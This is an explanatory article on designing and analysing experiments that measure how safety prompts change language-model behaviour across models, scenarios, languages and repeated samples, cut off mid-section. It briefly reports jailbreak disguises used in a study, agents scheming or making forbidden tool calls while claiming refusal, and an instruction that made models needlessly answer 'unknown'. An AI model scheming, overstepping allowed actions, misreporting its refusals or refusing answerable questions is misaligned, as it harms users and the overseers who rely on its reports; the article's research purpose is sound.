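# Statistical design of safety-prompt experiments across many AI models

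## What is a safety-prompt experiment, and where does its variation come from?

A safety prompt is text that someone adds to an AI model's instructions in the hope of making its behaviour safer. The models here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which respond to text with text. Their input includes the user's message and a system prompt from the developer who runs the service. The system prompt comes before the conversation, sets the model's role and rules, and is usually hidden from the user. Most safety prompts are placed there. They range from a single sentence, such as one telling the model to decline requests that could lead to physical harm, to several pages.

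A safety prompt can be added without retraining the model, but its effect varies. The same prompt can make one model more careful, leave a second unchanged, and make a third worse. A single model can also react differently from one request to the next, or when the same request is repeated. A safety-prompt experiment tries to measure the prompt's effect despite this variation by running models on the same requests with and without the prompt.

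### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to know whether one extra sentence makes models less likely to give dangerous help. It writes two system prompts that are identical except for that sentence. The prompt with the sentence is the treatment, and the prompt without it is the control. The team then collects 100 scenarios, which are tasks or requests to give the models, and picks five models as its model panel. It runs every model on every scenario ten times under each prompt, which produces 5 × 100 × 2 × 10 = 10,000 responses. The ten runs are repeated samples, which share the same model, scenario and prompt and differ only by chance. To check whether the result depends on the exact wording, the team can write the sentence in three ways. These wording variants bring the total to 20,000 responses, because there are now three treatment prompts and one control.

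A judge then decides which responses are unsafe. The judge can be a person, a program or another model. According to *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), a typical safety benchmark uses a second language model as the judge and reports the share of responses it labels harmful as the main result. Simple programs that search for telltale phrases do badly. In the experiment behind *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one such program labelled under 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. The language model that served as the main judge in that experiment agreed well with human labels (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But a model judge needs its own instructions, and their wording can also change the result.

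*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) reports a much larger experiment of this kind on 13 models. It used 72 system prompts, made up of eight families, each written at three levels of clarity and in three wordings. Each family had a different priority, such as refusing harmful requests, answering directly, or asking when the intent is unclear. The requests came from public test sets: 400 harmful ones from HarmBench; 450 from XSTest, some unsafe and some harmless but alarming in appearance; and 2,520 from IHEval that test how models handle instructions of different rank. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged each response three times without seeing the system prompt, so the prompt's purpose could not influence its judgment. Refusals made up 20.8% of responses under the "Refuse" prompts and 15.5% under the other seven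 families.

That comparison sets one kind of system prompt against others, not a safety prompt against no safety prompt. Ten of the models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them), and these answered all 850 HarmBench and XSTest requests. The three commercial models cost more to run and received only 28 to 30 requests each. The total of about 2.42 million responses is almost exactly one per model, request and system prompt, so the experiment varies the wording but apparently has no repeated samples. When two wordings drew different answers to the same request, the data cannot show whether the wording or chance caused the difference.

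### Why the same input gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *T* is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities. Software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a customer-service example with four candidate tokens. At a temperature of 1, the most likely token, which looks up the customer's order, has a probability of 0.64, and the second most likely, which escalates the case, has 0.20. A temperature of 0.5 raises the first probability to 0.87, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.45. Because each token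 becomes part of the input for the next, an unlikely draw early on can change the rest of the response. With a dangerous request, the first few words may determine whether the model refuses.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is determined by a starting value called the seed. If the seed and everything else stay the same, the generator produces the same draws and the run gives the same results.

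Even at a temperature of zero, when the software always picks the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, identical inputs often give different outputs. A 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The tokens' scores therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is, which is enough to change the software's pick when two tokens have nearly equal scores.

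The company sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the replies diverged further from there. After the engineers rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies matched. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt such routines. In the company's own speed test, they took 42 seconds to do a job that normally takes 26. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites earlier work that found differences in the final answers as well as the phrasing.

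An experimenter can control much of this when running an open-weight model, but often not when renting a commercial one. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but its default. OpenAI's interface also rejects the setting for its reasoning models, while DeepSeek's accepts it but ignores it, according to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026). Ignoring the setting is worse than rejecting it, because a team could report a temperature of zero that never applied. Setting a seed may not make outputs repeatable either, since OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* offers only a "best effort". And if the scenario has the model act as an agent that searches the web or queries a database, the web page or database may change between runs, which no seed can prevent.

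Even where temperature zero is available, it is a doubtful way to remove chance variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless temperature zero is the setting under study. For example, if the answer is a single token, safe or unsafe, a model that gives the unsafe answer in 60% of runs at its normal temperature gives it every time at zero, and a model that gives it in 45% of runs never does. A safety prompt that lowered the rate from 60% to 45% would then appear to eliminate unsafe answers, and one that lowered it from 45% to 5% would appear to have no effect. The alternative is to leave the temperature unchanged, sample repeatedly and estimate the rate.

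### The data grid and the treatment effect

The results of the team's experiment form a grid with four dimensions: model, scenario, prompt condition and sample. Each entry is 1 if the judge called that response unsafe and 0 if not. The team tests every model on every scenario under both conditions, and each repeated sample belongs to just one combination of model, scenario and condition. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, describes evaluation data in general this way, with repeats inside test items, items inside subject areas, and several models taking the same items. Ten responses to one scenario show a lot about that scenario but very little about others, so 10,000 responses are not 10,000 independent observations.

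For one model and one scenario, the treatment effect is the share of unsafe responses with the safety prompt minus the share without it. A negative number means the safety prompt helped. Here are invented results for one model on three scenarios, with ten samples in each condition.

| Scenario | Unsafe, control | Unsafe, safety prompt | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | −20 points |
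| 2 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | −30 points |
| 3 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | −10 points |
| Average | 50% | 30% | −20 points |

The reliability of such figures depends on their standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. For a rate *p* from *n* independent responses, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so a rate of 50% from ten responses has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.

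The table also shows why the team tests both conditions on the same scenarios. The scenarios differ enormously in how much trouble they cause, from 10% unsafe responses to 90% in the control column. Had the team used one set of scenarios for the control and a different set for the treatment, an unlucky split could have swamped the effect. With the spread in this table, the average difference would have a standard error of about 31 points. Taking the difference within each scenario first cancels the part of the difficulty that both conditions share, and the standard error drops to about 6. In general the variance of a difference is

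Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

and the last term, the covariance, is large when the scenarios that are hard under one condition are also hard under the other. Miller recommends this paired comparison for two models that answer the same questions, calling the gain in precision "free". The algebra is the same for one model under two prompts.

### Chance variation and heterogeneity

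Pairing deals with the difficulty of the scenarios. Two kinds of variation in the treatment effect itself remain, and they call for different remedies.

A safety prompt that has no effect can appear to help some models and harm others by chance. Suppose the true rate of unsafe responses to a scenario is 50% in every model on the panel, with or without the prompt. With 20 samples per condition, the estimated effect has a standard error of 16 points, and about a quarter of the models will show an apparent effect of 20 points or more in one direction or the other. With 2,000 samples per condition, the standard error falls to 1.6 points and apparent effects this large virtually disappear.

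If 20-point differences between models are still there after 2,000 samples, they are real. This is heterogeneity: the safety prompt has different effects in different models, or on different scenarios. Its standard deviation, written τ (tau), describes the models and scenarios themselves, and further sampling measures it more accurately without making it any smaller. Miller's breakdown of the variance of an average score, carried over to treatment effects, keeps the two apart. For one model tested on *n* scenarios, drawn at random from a larger pool, with *K* samples per condition,

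variance of the average effect = (τ² + σ²/*K*) / *n*

where τ² is the variance of the true effect between scenarios and σ² is the chance variance of a difference based on one sample per condition. Raising *K* shrinks only the second term. In an example of Miller's with ordinary scores, going from one sample per question to two cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds. More scenarios do shrink the whole expression, which gives a firmer average, but the effects behind the average stay as different from each other as they were.

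### Main effects and interactions

When a safety prompt's effect differs between models, statisticians call this an interaction between model and prompt. The smallest example needs two models and two conditions, and its percentages are rates of unsafe responses.

| | Control | Safety prompt | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 30% | −20 points |
| Model B | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
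| Average | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The safety prompt's main effect is its average effect across the models, which here is zero. The interaction is how much the effect depends on the model, which here is a gap of 40 points between A and B. A team that published only the average would conclude that the prompt does nothing, although it helps one model and harms the other. Collecting more samples would narrow the confidence interval around zero, making the wrong conclusion look better supported.

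To estimate an interaction, researchers need repeated samples. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, gave 12 models ten versions of a prompt asking for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, and ran each pair of model and prompt 100 times. The task has nothing to do with safety, but the grid is the same. They split each score into parts:

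score = overall mean + model + prompt + (model × prompt) + chance

The fourth part is the interaction, which is what remains of a pair's average after subtracting the model's general level and the prompt's general effect. With only one run per pair, no analysis can separate the fourth part from the fifth.

Gupta and Tanwisuth's results contain both patterns. Their main statistical model had terms for the model, the prompt family and the level of clarity, but it didn't let a family's effect differ by model, so any such differences went into the residual error. They checked the direction of the effects separately. All 13 models were more inclined to refuse under the "Refuse" prompts than under the "Answer" prompts, so the average is a fair summary of that result. The prompts had a smaller effect on how well models told safe requests from unsafe ones, and its direction varied from model to model,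 so the average is a poor guide to any particular model.

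## How much does the effect of a safety prompt vary?

Researchers have varied the model, the scenario, the language and the form of the prompt, and have also repeated the same test unchanged, but they have rarely done more than two of these in one experiment. Most of them count safe responses instead of unsafe ones, so the signs are reversed and a positive effect is an improvement.

### Models

The simplest experiment compares a model's responses with and without a safety prompt. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with five small open-weight models in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. They took 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public test set, and disguised each one with six jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safety training. One asks the model to play a character without morals. The safety prompt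 told the model that it was a safe, helpful and harmless assistant and should refuse harmful requests "politely but firmly". Another language model judged the responses.

| Model | Safe, no prompt | Safe, with prompt | Gain | Share of unsafe responses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Think | 52.0% | 90.8% | +38.8 points | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 98.8% | +23.2 points | 95% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0% | 94.6% | +15.6 points | 74% |
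| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3% | 94.9% | +10.6 points | 68% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5% | 95.5% | +9.0 points | 67% |

The prompt helped all five models, but the largest gain was four times the smallest. Much of that gap comes from differences in how often the models gave unsafe responses without the prompt. Llama-2 did so for only 13.5% of the attacks, so it could not have improved by more than 13.5 percentage points. The last column shows much less variation, so how much the effect varies depends partly on the scale used to measure it.

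Newer models show a similar pattern. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as agents in 1,072 simulated work scenarios. In one scenario, the agent handles a building permit. According to a summary, the building has passed every inspection, but the records show it still needs a fire-safety inspection. GPT-5.4, playing the user, presses the agent to close the permit anyway. Each agent went through every scenario with each of two prompts. The "Trust" prompt told the agent it was trusted to work independently within normal limits. The "Warning" prompt told it that actions outside those limits were strictly prohibited and that it must watch for the risks of its own actions.

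Agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of the runs. Most models behaved unsafely less often under the Warning prompt, and the drop was large for several that were often unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were unsafe in fewer than 10% of runs overall, so they had little room to improve (a floor effect). The Warning prompt reduced unsafe behavior more when an agent might exceed its authority or pursue the wrong goal than when the risk came from misleading information, as in the permit scenario.

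The large drops are too big to be due to chance. With 1,072 scenarios, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, even before accounting for pairing. But the experiment had no runs without either prompt, so the Warning prompt may have made agents more careful, or the Trust prompt may have made them less careful.

In both experiments the effect mostly ran in one direction. The best evidence of an effect that ran in both directions comes from an experiment on scaffolds. A scaffold is software that wraps a model, breaks a task into several calls to it and adds instructions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models without a scaffold and with each of three scaffolds, on 2,617 questions from four safety test sets. Gringras preregistered the study, filing his hypotheses and planned analysis before he collected the data. He analysed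 60,112 of the 62,808 responses after exclusions. A scaffold is not a safety prompt, but much of it is added text, and the data form the same kind of grid.

One test set measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits a question into sub-questions, answers each separately and then combines the answers. The table shows the share of answers that were not sycophantic.

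| Model | No scaffold | Map-reduce | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 points |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 points |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 points |

Each model answered about 500 questions per condition, so the estimated effect for each model has a standard error of about 3 points. The opposite changes in Opus and Llama 4 are therefore too large to be sampling noise, but averaging across models hides them. The scaffold also narrowed the range of scores across models, from 11–49% without it to 30–46% with it.

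The sixth model is missing because the requests meant for Gemini 3 Pro had gone to the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a February 2026 post about the same experiment, included those responses and reported an average effect on sycophancy of +2.1 to +2.5 points for every scaffold. In the corrected paper, the average for map-reduce is +0.4 points. With so few models, an error in one can noticeably change the average.

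### Lost answer options

Over all four test sets, map-reduce lowered the share of safe responses by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). Gringras traced the text that passed from call to call and found that part of this drop had a more mundane explanation than the scaffold making models less safe.

Three of the four test sets are multiple choice. When a model split a question into sub-questions, it usually left out the answer options. In a sample of 150 questions, option labels appeared in 75 of the prompts for the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 sub-question prompts it produced. The final prompt included the full question again, but the model had to choose an option using sub-question answers written without the options.

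Gringras put the options back for 200 questions, half from BBQ (a test for social bias) and half from TruthfulQA (a test for common misconceptions). This recovered 91% of the loss in Opus, 66% in DeepSeek, 63% in Mistral and 40% in GPT-5.2, but none of the 7.5-point loss in Llama 4. These shares are imprecise (the interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%), and putting the options back also changed the instructions for the sub-questions. The February post had concluded that the scaffold finding "was actually a format finding". The paper's October version is rightly more cautious.

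Lost options may not explain the split on sycophancy, because none of the 200 questions were on that subject. Gringras offers another possible explanation, which is that some sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus did this for half of the questions, and gave a non-sycophantic answer to 19% of those, compared with 46% of the others. This correlation may not be causal, since questions that invite such repetition may be harder to begin with.

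A safety prompt could distort a score in a similar way. If it led a model to answer in careful prose when the scoring program expected a single letter, the score would change for reasons unrelated to safety.

### "Review for bias"

Gringras also ran a closer test of a safety prompt, which kept the number of calls fixed and changed only their instructions. All six models answered 300 BBQ questions directly and through chains of four calls. With neutral instructions, the chain changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Accuracy fell in all six when the instructions forcefully told the model to review the answer for bias, with drops ranging from 2.3 points in Opus to 22.0 in Mistral.

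The detailed results suggest that the instruction mostly made the models too cautious to give answers that were in the passage, although the February post summarized the result as worse bias. Some BBQ passages give the answer to the question, and in others the right answer is "unknown". Most of the loss in accuracy came from passages that give the answer, where the share of "unknown" responses rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. Mistral's accuracy on these questions fell by 44 points.

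On TruthfulQA, similarly forceful instructions to look for misconceptions raised accuracy in all six models. The gains ranged from 0.4 percentage points in Opus, which already scored 98.3%, to 18.7 in Llama 4. Each instruction therefore moved the models in a consistent direction, but by very different amounts. Gringras reports these results descriptively, without the statistical tests he had registered for them.

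### Scenarios and languages

Effects on different scenarios can cancel out in an average, just as effects on different models can. The average sycophancy effect of +0.4 points comes from 2,473 model-question pairs with usable answers in both conditions. Under map-reduce, 336 pairs changed from sycophantic to non-sycophantic and 330 changed the other way. More than a quarter of the pairs changed, but the net gain was only 0.2 points. Each pair was run only once per condition, so an unknown number of these changes are due to chance.

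Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, changed the language in which the scenario took place. Ten agents live in a simulated residential facility under an authority figure, and over 15 turns the situation becomes more and more coercive. Some or all of the agents receive a safety prompt of about 200 tokens that tells them to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. The outcome is an index built from keyword counts:

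index = *z*(private thoughts) + *z*(sexual content) − *z*(protective speech)

Each *z* is a distance from the mean in standard deviations, and a higher index is meant to indicate a sicker group. In an exploratory experiment with 150 runs, Fukui compared groups where all ten agents had the prompt with groups where none did. The prompt lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English (95% interval 1.06 to 3.24) and raised it by 0.77 in Japanese (0.06 to 1.92).

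Fukui then extended the experiment to 16 languages and 1,174 runs. The index fell in eight languages, most in English, Russian and Turkish, and rose in the other eight, most in Dutch, Italian and French. This split is limited evidence of a reversal, because Fukui grouped the languages by the sign of their estimated change, and noisy estimates around zero would also split into two groups that way. The rises in Thai, Chinese and Korean were small, and with 15 runs per condition they could easily be noise. Taken together, the eight languages with increases showed no statistically significant rise as more agents received the prompt, while the other eight showed a clear fall. These results suggest that the prompt worked in about half the languages and did little in most of the rest, with a possible reversal in a few.

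It is also unclear how bad a higher index is. The two groups of languages differed measurably only in private thoughts, which the program recognised by brackets or asterisks, and not in sexual content or protective speech. The safety prompt was always in English, even when the agents conversed in one of the other 15 languages. The effect of language also depends on the model. When Fukui repeated the comparison on three model families, the improvement in English appeared in all three, but the reversal in Japanese did not.

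### The form of the prompt

Wang and colleagues also tested a task prompt, which described the model's job rather than what the model was, as the role prompt had. The job was to give helpful, accurate and safe responses and refuse harmful requests. They then added few-shot examples, short sample conversations for the model to imitate, to each prompt. One version used three harmless exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France. In the published averages, these examples raised the share of safe responses by 2.0 percentage points under the role prompt and lowered it by 6.6 under the task prompt.

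The −6.6 average includes all five models, but the +2.0 average leaves out Qwen3-8B-Think, the version that reasons before answering, which lost 5.0 points. With that model included, the average is +0.1. Without it, the other four average +1.4, and the published +2.0 matches the average of only the three models that improved.

The loss under the task prompt is more robust, but it varies widely between models. Qwen-7B-Chat lost 21.2 points and Qwen3-8B gained 4.7. If the five models were a random sample from a larger population, the 95% confidence interval for the population's average effect would run from about −19 to +5 points. The results also depend on the scenarios. Across all four test sets that Wang and colleagues used, the average effects were −0.6 points for the role prompt and −3.0 for the task prompt.

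Their explanation is that examples reinforce a role but distract from a task. This may be right, but they tested only one phrasing of each prompt, so the difference could come from the specific wording. Finding out would require testing several wordings of each kind of prompt.

### Repeated samples

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much responses vary when the prompt stays the same. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures and no system prompt. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

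Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. A single response disagreed with the majority of the 20 responses 7.6% of the time. Part of that disagreement came from mixing temperatures. With the temperature fixed, the rate was 2.3% at zero and 5.8% at one. These two figures slightly understate the disagreement, because Larsen compared each response with the majority of a group of five that included it.

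Some of the variation comes from the judge. When Larsen kept only the responses on which two judges agreed, the share of requests with more than one label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%.

The instability is concentrated in certain kinds of request. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By that standard, 89% of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. This complicates safety-prompt experiments, because the borderline requests whose responses a prompt is most likely to change are also the ones whose responses vary most by chance.

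Larsen's figures allow a rough estimate of how much chance can shift an average effect. The variance of one safe-or-unsafe response, *p*(1 − *p*), is never more than *p*. If *p* is the probability of the less common label, it averages at most about 0.076 here. With one response per condition for each of *n* requests, therefore,

standard error of the average effect ≤ √(2 × 0.076 / *n*)

This gives about 1.3 points for 876 requests and 3.9 points for 100. With a single run per condition, the measured effect for one request can only be −100, 0 or +100 points. Chance therefore has little effect on an average over many requests, but it makes the result for any single request very unreliable.

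### Agents

An agent takes many steps, so a small change in its instructions or surroundings has more chances to alter the outcome. Experiments from 2026 gave agents an opportunity to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue goals of their own, in four realistic settings. By default the agents almost never did, and the highest rate was 3%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Prompt snippets designed to encourage independence and the pursuit of goals could produce high rates, but snippets taken from real agent products rarely did. The high rates were also fragile, since removing a single tool could cut the rate from 59% to 7%. Closer oversight sometimes increased scheming.

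This makes it hard to test a safety prompt cleanly. Under default conditions, there is almost no scheming for the prompt to prevent. If researchers first provoke scheming, the prompt's effect may depend on details such as which tools the agent has.

In a more systematic study, *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of an agent's environment, six strategic and six not, and estimated how much each one changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. In an article on this work, UK AISI (the AI Security Institute) warns that an agent may delete important material because of a misunderstanding or conflicting instructions, with no bad intent. Such misunderstandings could make a safety prompt's effect vary across models, because a prompt that cleared one up would help only the models that had misunderstood.

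### Which source is largest?

The table gives the standard deviation of the effect across models for seven changes of prompt or scaffold, calculated from published figures for individual models.

| Source | Change | Test set | Models | Range of effects (points) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Role prompt added | AdvBench | 5 | +9.0 to +38.8 | 12.2 |
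| Wang and colleagues | Task prompt added | AdvBench | 5 | +6.2 to +25.4 | 7.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | Harmless examples added to role prompt | AdvBench | 5 | −5.0 to +4.3 | 3.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Harmless examples added to task prompt | AdvBench | 5 | −21.2 to +4.7 | 9.7 |
| Gringras | Map-reduce scaffold | Sycophancy | 5 | −16.8 to +18.8 | 12.9 |
| Gringras | Forceful review for bias | BBQ | 6 | −22.0 to −2.3 | 7.6 |
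| Gringras | Forceful review for misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 6 | +0.4 to +18.7 | 6.8 |

Chance inflates these standard deviations, but usually not by much. For map-reduce, subtracting the variance due to a standard error of 3 points lowers the standard deviation from 12.9 to √(12.9² − 3²), or about 12.5, which is an estimate of τ between models. In most rows, models differ by much more than the 1 to 4 points that chance contributes to an average over a hundred or more scenarios.

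The effect can vary just as much between test sets. The review instruction used on BBQ lowered average accuracy by 9.7 points, while the one used on TruthfulQA raised it by 7.5 points, although the two instructions were also worded differently. The effect of language is harder to compare because Fukui's index can't be converted to percentage points.

Gringras attributes 15.1% of the variation in outcomes to the choice of test set and 0.5% to the scaffold. Neither figure measures how much the scaffold's effect varies. Test sets account for a large share because some are much harder than others, whatever the scaffold. The scaffold's share reflects its average effect, in which Opus's loss and Llama 4's gain cancel out.

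The estimates of τ are themselves very uncertain, because they come from so few models. If the true effects follow a normal distribution and chance error is small, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation *s* from *m* models is

*s*√((*m* − 1)/*χ*²₀.₉₇₅) to *s*√((*m* − 1)/*χ*²₀.₀₂₅)

where the *χ*² terms are the 97.5% and 2.5% points of the chi-squared distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom. For five models, the interval runs from 0.60 to 2.87 times the estimate, so the 12.9 points for map-reduce could be anything from 8 to 37. Three models, the number in Fukui's final comparison, give a range from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate. Twelve models narrow it to between 0.71 and 1.70.

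Five or six models were enough for Gringras to show that effects differ, but too few to measure how much they would differ in models outside the panel. The same is true of the five models in the few-shot experiment, three of which are Qwen models and may resemble each other. Larsen tested four models without a safety prompt, so those results show only chance variation. The panels of Jia and colleagues, with 12 models, and Gupta and Tanwisuth, with 13, are large enough for a useful estimate of τ. However, each commercial model in the panel of 13 received 30 or fewer requests, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

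## What should a safety prompt be compared with?

The simplest control is the same system prompt without the safety text, which Wang and colleagues used for their role prompt. This is enough for a developer who only wants to know whether a particular text makes a product safer. It is a weak control for finding out why the text works, because adding any text changes several things at once. The input gets longer, some existing instructions may end up further from the user's request, and the tone may become stricter. The new text may also lead the model to respond as it would to a test. If one of these changes produced the effect, text with no safety content could have produced it too.

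Length alone can change how often a model refuses. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded harmful agent tasks with up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, or by half according to the results section. But GPT-4.1-nano's rate began to climb quickly only beyond 10,000 tokens, which is far longer than a typical safety prompt, so length is unlikely to explain the effect of a single sentence.

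A more serious worry is that a prompt's content matters less than its presence. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested a generic warning for agents whose tools sometimes fail without an error message. One group of runs received the warning with the faulty result, and a placebo group received the same warning with a later result. Correct timing raised the share of completed tasks by only 0.9 percentage points (95% interval −4.4 to 6.1). Attaching the warning to every result raised it by 14 points in one model and 21 in the other, compared with no warning. In *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a preregistered experiment on small coding models, a placebo prompt stripped of its useful content led to 12 successes, against 10 for the real prompt. These numbers are too small to rank the two prompts, but a comparison with no prompt could easily have led readers to credit the content.

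### The alternatives

Suppose the safety prompt is "Decline any request that could lead to physical harm." The example sentences in this table also have nine words each.

| Control | Example | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | | The whole effect of adding the text |
| Neutral text of equal length | "The assistant runs on servers in several different regions." | The effect of a safety command, with length held constant |
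| Instruction on an unrelated subject | "Convert any measurement that appears in feet to metres." | The effect of the safety content, with one extra command in both prompts |
| Opposite instruction | "Answer any request, even one that risks physical harm." | The distance between two prompts that push in opposite directions |
| Safety prompt minus one sentence | | What that sentence adds to the others |

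Comparing the control prompt with a paraphrase of it shows how much the outcome changes when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. A safety prompt should change the outcome by more than that.

Matching the length takes little work. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether harmful examples in a prompt lead models to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Its safe control texts differed in length from the harmful ones, so the researchers rewrote all 16 to within two words of their counterparts and reran the experiment. The safe texts still produced no harmful answers and the harmful texts had the same effect as before, which ruled out length as the explanation. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies with a neutral phrase, repeated until the word counts matched.

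Neutral text is harder to find. A phrase repeated many times looks odd and may itself suggest a test. *PsyAgent* (2026), which gives models personality profiles to imitate, replaced the right profile with a mismatched one of nearly the same length (514 tokens on average). The researchers warn that the mismatched profile may have introduced contradictory cues, in which case part of the measured benefit comes from a bad control. An unrelated instruction carries a similar risk if the model can't easily follow it while doing the scenario's task. Using two or three different neutral texts shows whether the choice of text affects the results.

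### Opposite suffixes in the GAP study

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models as agents with simulated workplace tools in fields such as medicine, finance and law. In 42 scenarios, a user tried to get the agent to make a forbidden tool call, such as one that fetches patient records. Every run used a base system prompt for the field, followed by one of two suffixes or nothing. The safety-reinforced suffix told the model to verify that each action was authorised, to leave sensitive personal data alone without explicit permission, and to explain a refusal "rather than proceeding with tool calls". The tool-encouraging suffix told it to call all relevant tools before responding. The "neutral" condition had no suffix, so it is a no-prompt control and does not hold prompt length constant.

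The table shows the share of runs without a forbidden call. Each rate comes from about 756 runs.

| Model | Neutral | Safety | Tool-encouraging | Safety minus neutral | Safety minus tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | +15 points | +21 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | +42 points | +57 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | +24 points | +33 points |
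| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | +17 points | −12 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | +34 points | +39 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | +37 points | +45 points |

The safety suffix helped all six models when compared with no suffix. The improvements remained statistically significant when Cartagena and Teixeira kept only one of the repeated runs per configuration. The same suffix looks 5 to 15 points more effective in five models, and harmful in DeepSeek, when the control is the opposite instruction. An experiment with only the two suffixes, like the Trust and Warning prompts of Jia and colleagues, would have produced only the last column, which isn't enough to explain why DeepSeek's number is negative.

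The third condition helps explain this. When DeepSeek was told to use more tools, its average fell from 3.4 calls per run to 1.8, and the share of runs without any call rose from 7% to 35%. A run without tool calls can't contain a forbidden one, so it counts as safe. Nobody knows why DeepSeek reacted this way, but the result shows that reversing an instruction's meaning doesn't necessarily reverse its effect.

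The safety suffix raises a similar doubt, since it also discourages tool use. Among DeepSeek's runs with at least one call, the safe share was 14% without a suffix and 19% with the safety suffix, a gain of 5 points instead of 17. That comparison is rough because the suffix changes which runs contain a call. A better test would add a control suffix such as "Before calling any tool, verify that its arguments are complete and correctly formatted", which also makes the model check before acting but doesn't mention permission. The experiment cost about $120 in fees, so a fourth condition would have added roughly $40.

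The study is named after runs in which the model refused in its text but made the forbidden call anyway. The safety suffix reduced such runs from 21% to 7% of GPT-5.2's total, but 219 remained across the six models.

### Rewording as a baseline for noise

A five-day project in 2026 measured how much ordinary rewording changes the results of alignment tests for dishonesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy. The team had GPT-4o-mini rewrite seven user prompts in 26 ways, from typos and formatting to changes of tone. They ran each original prompt 20 times and each rewording four times on each of 14 models.

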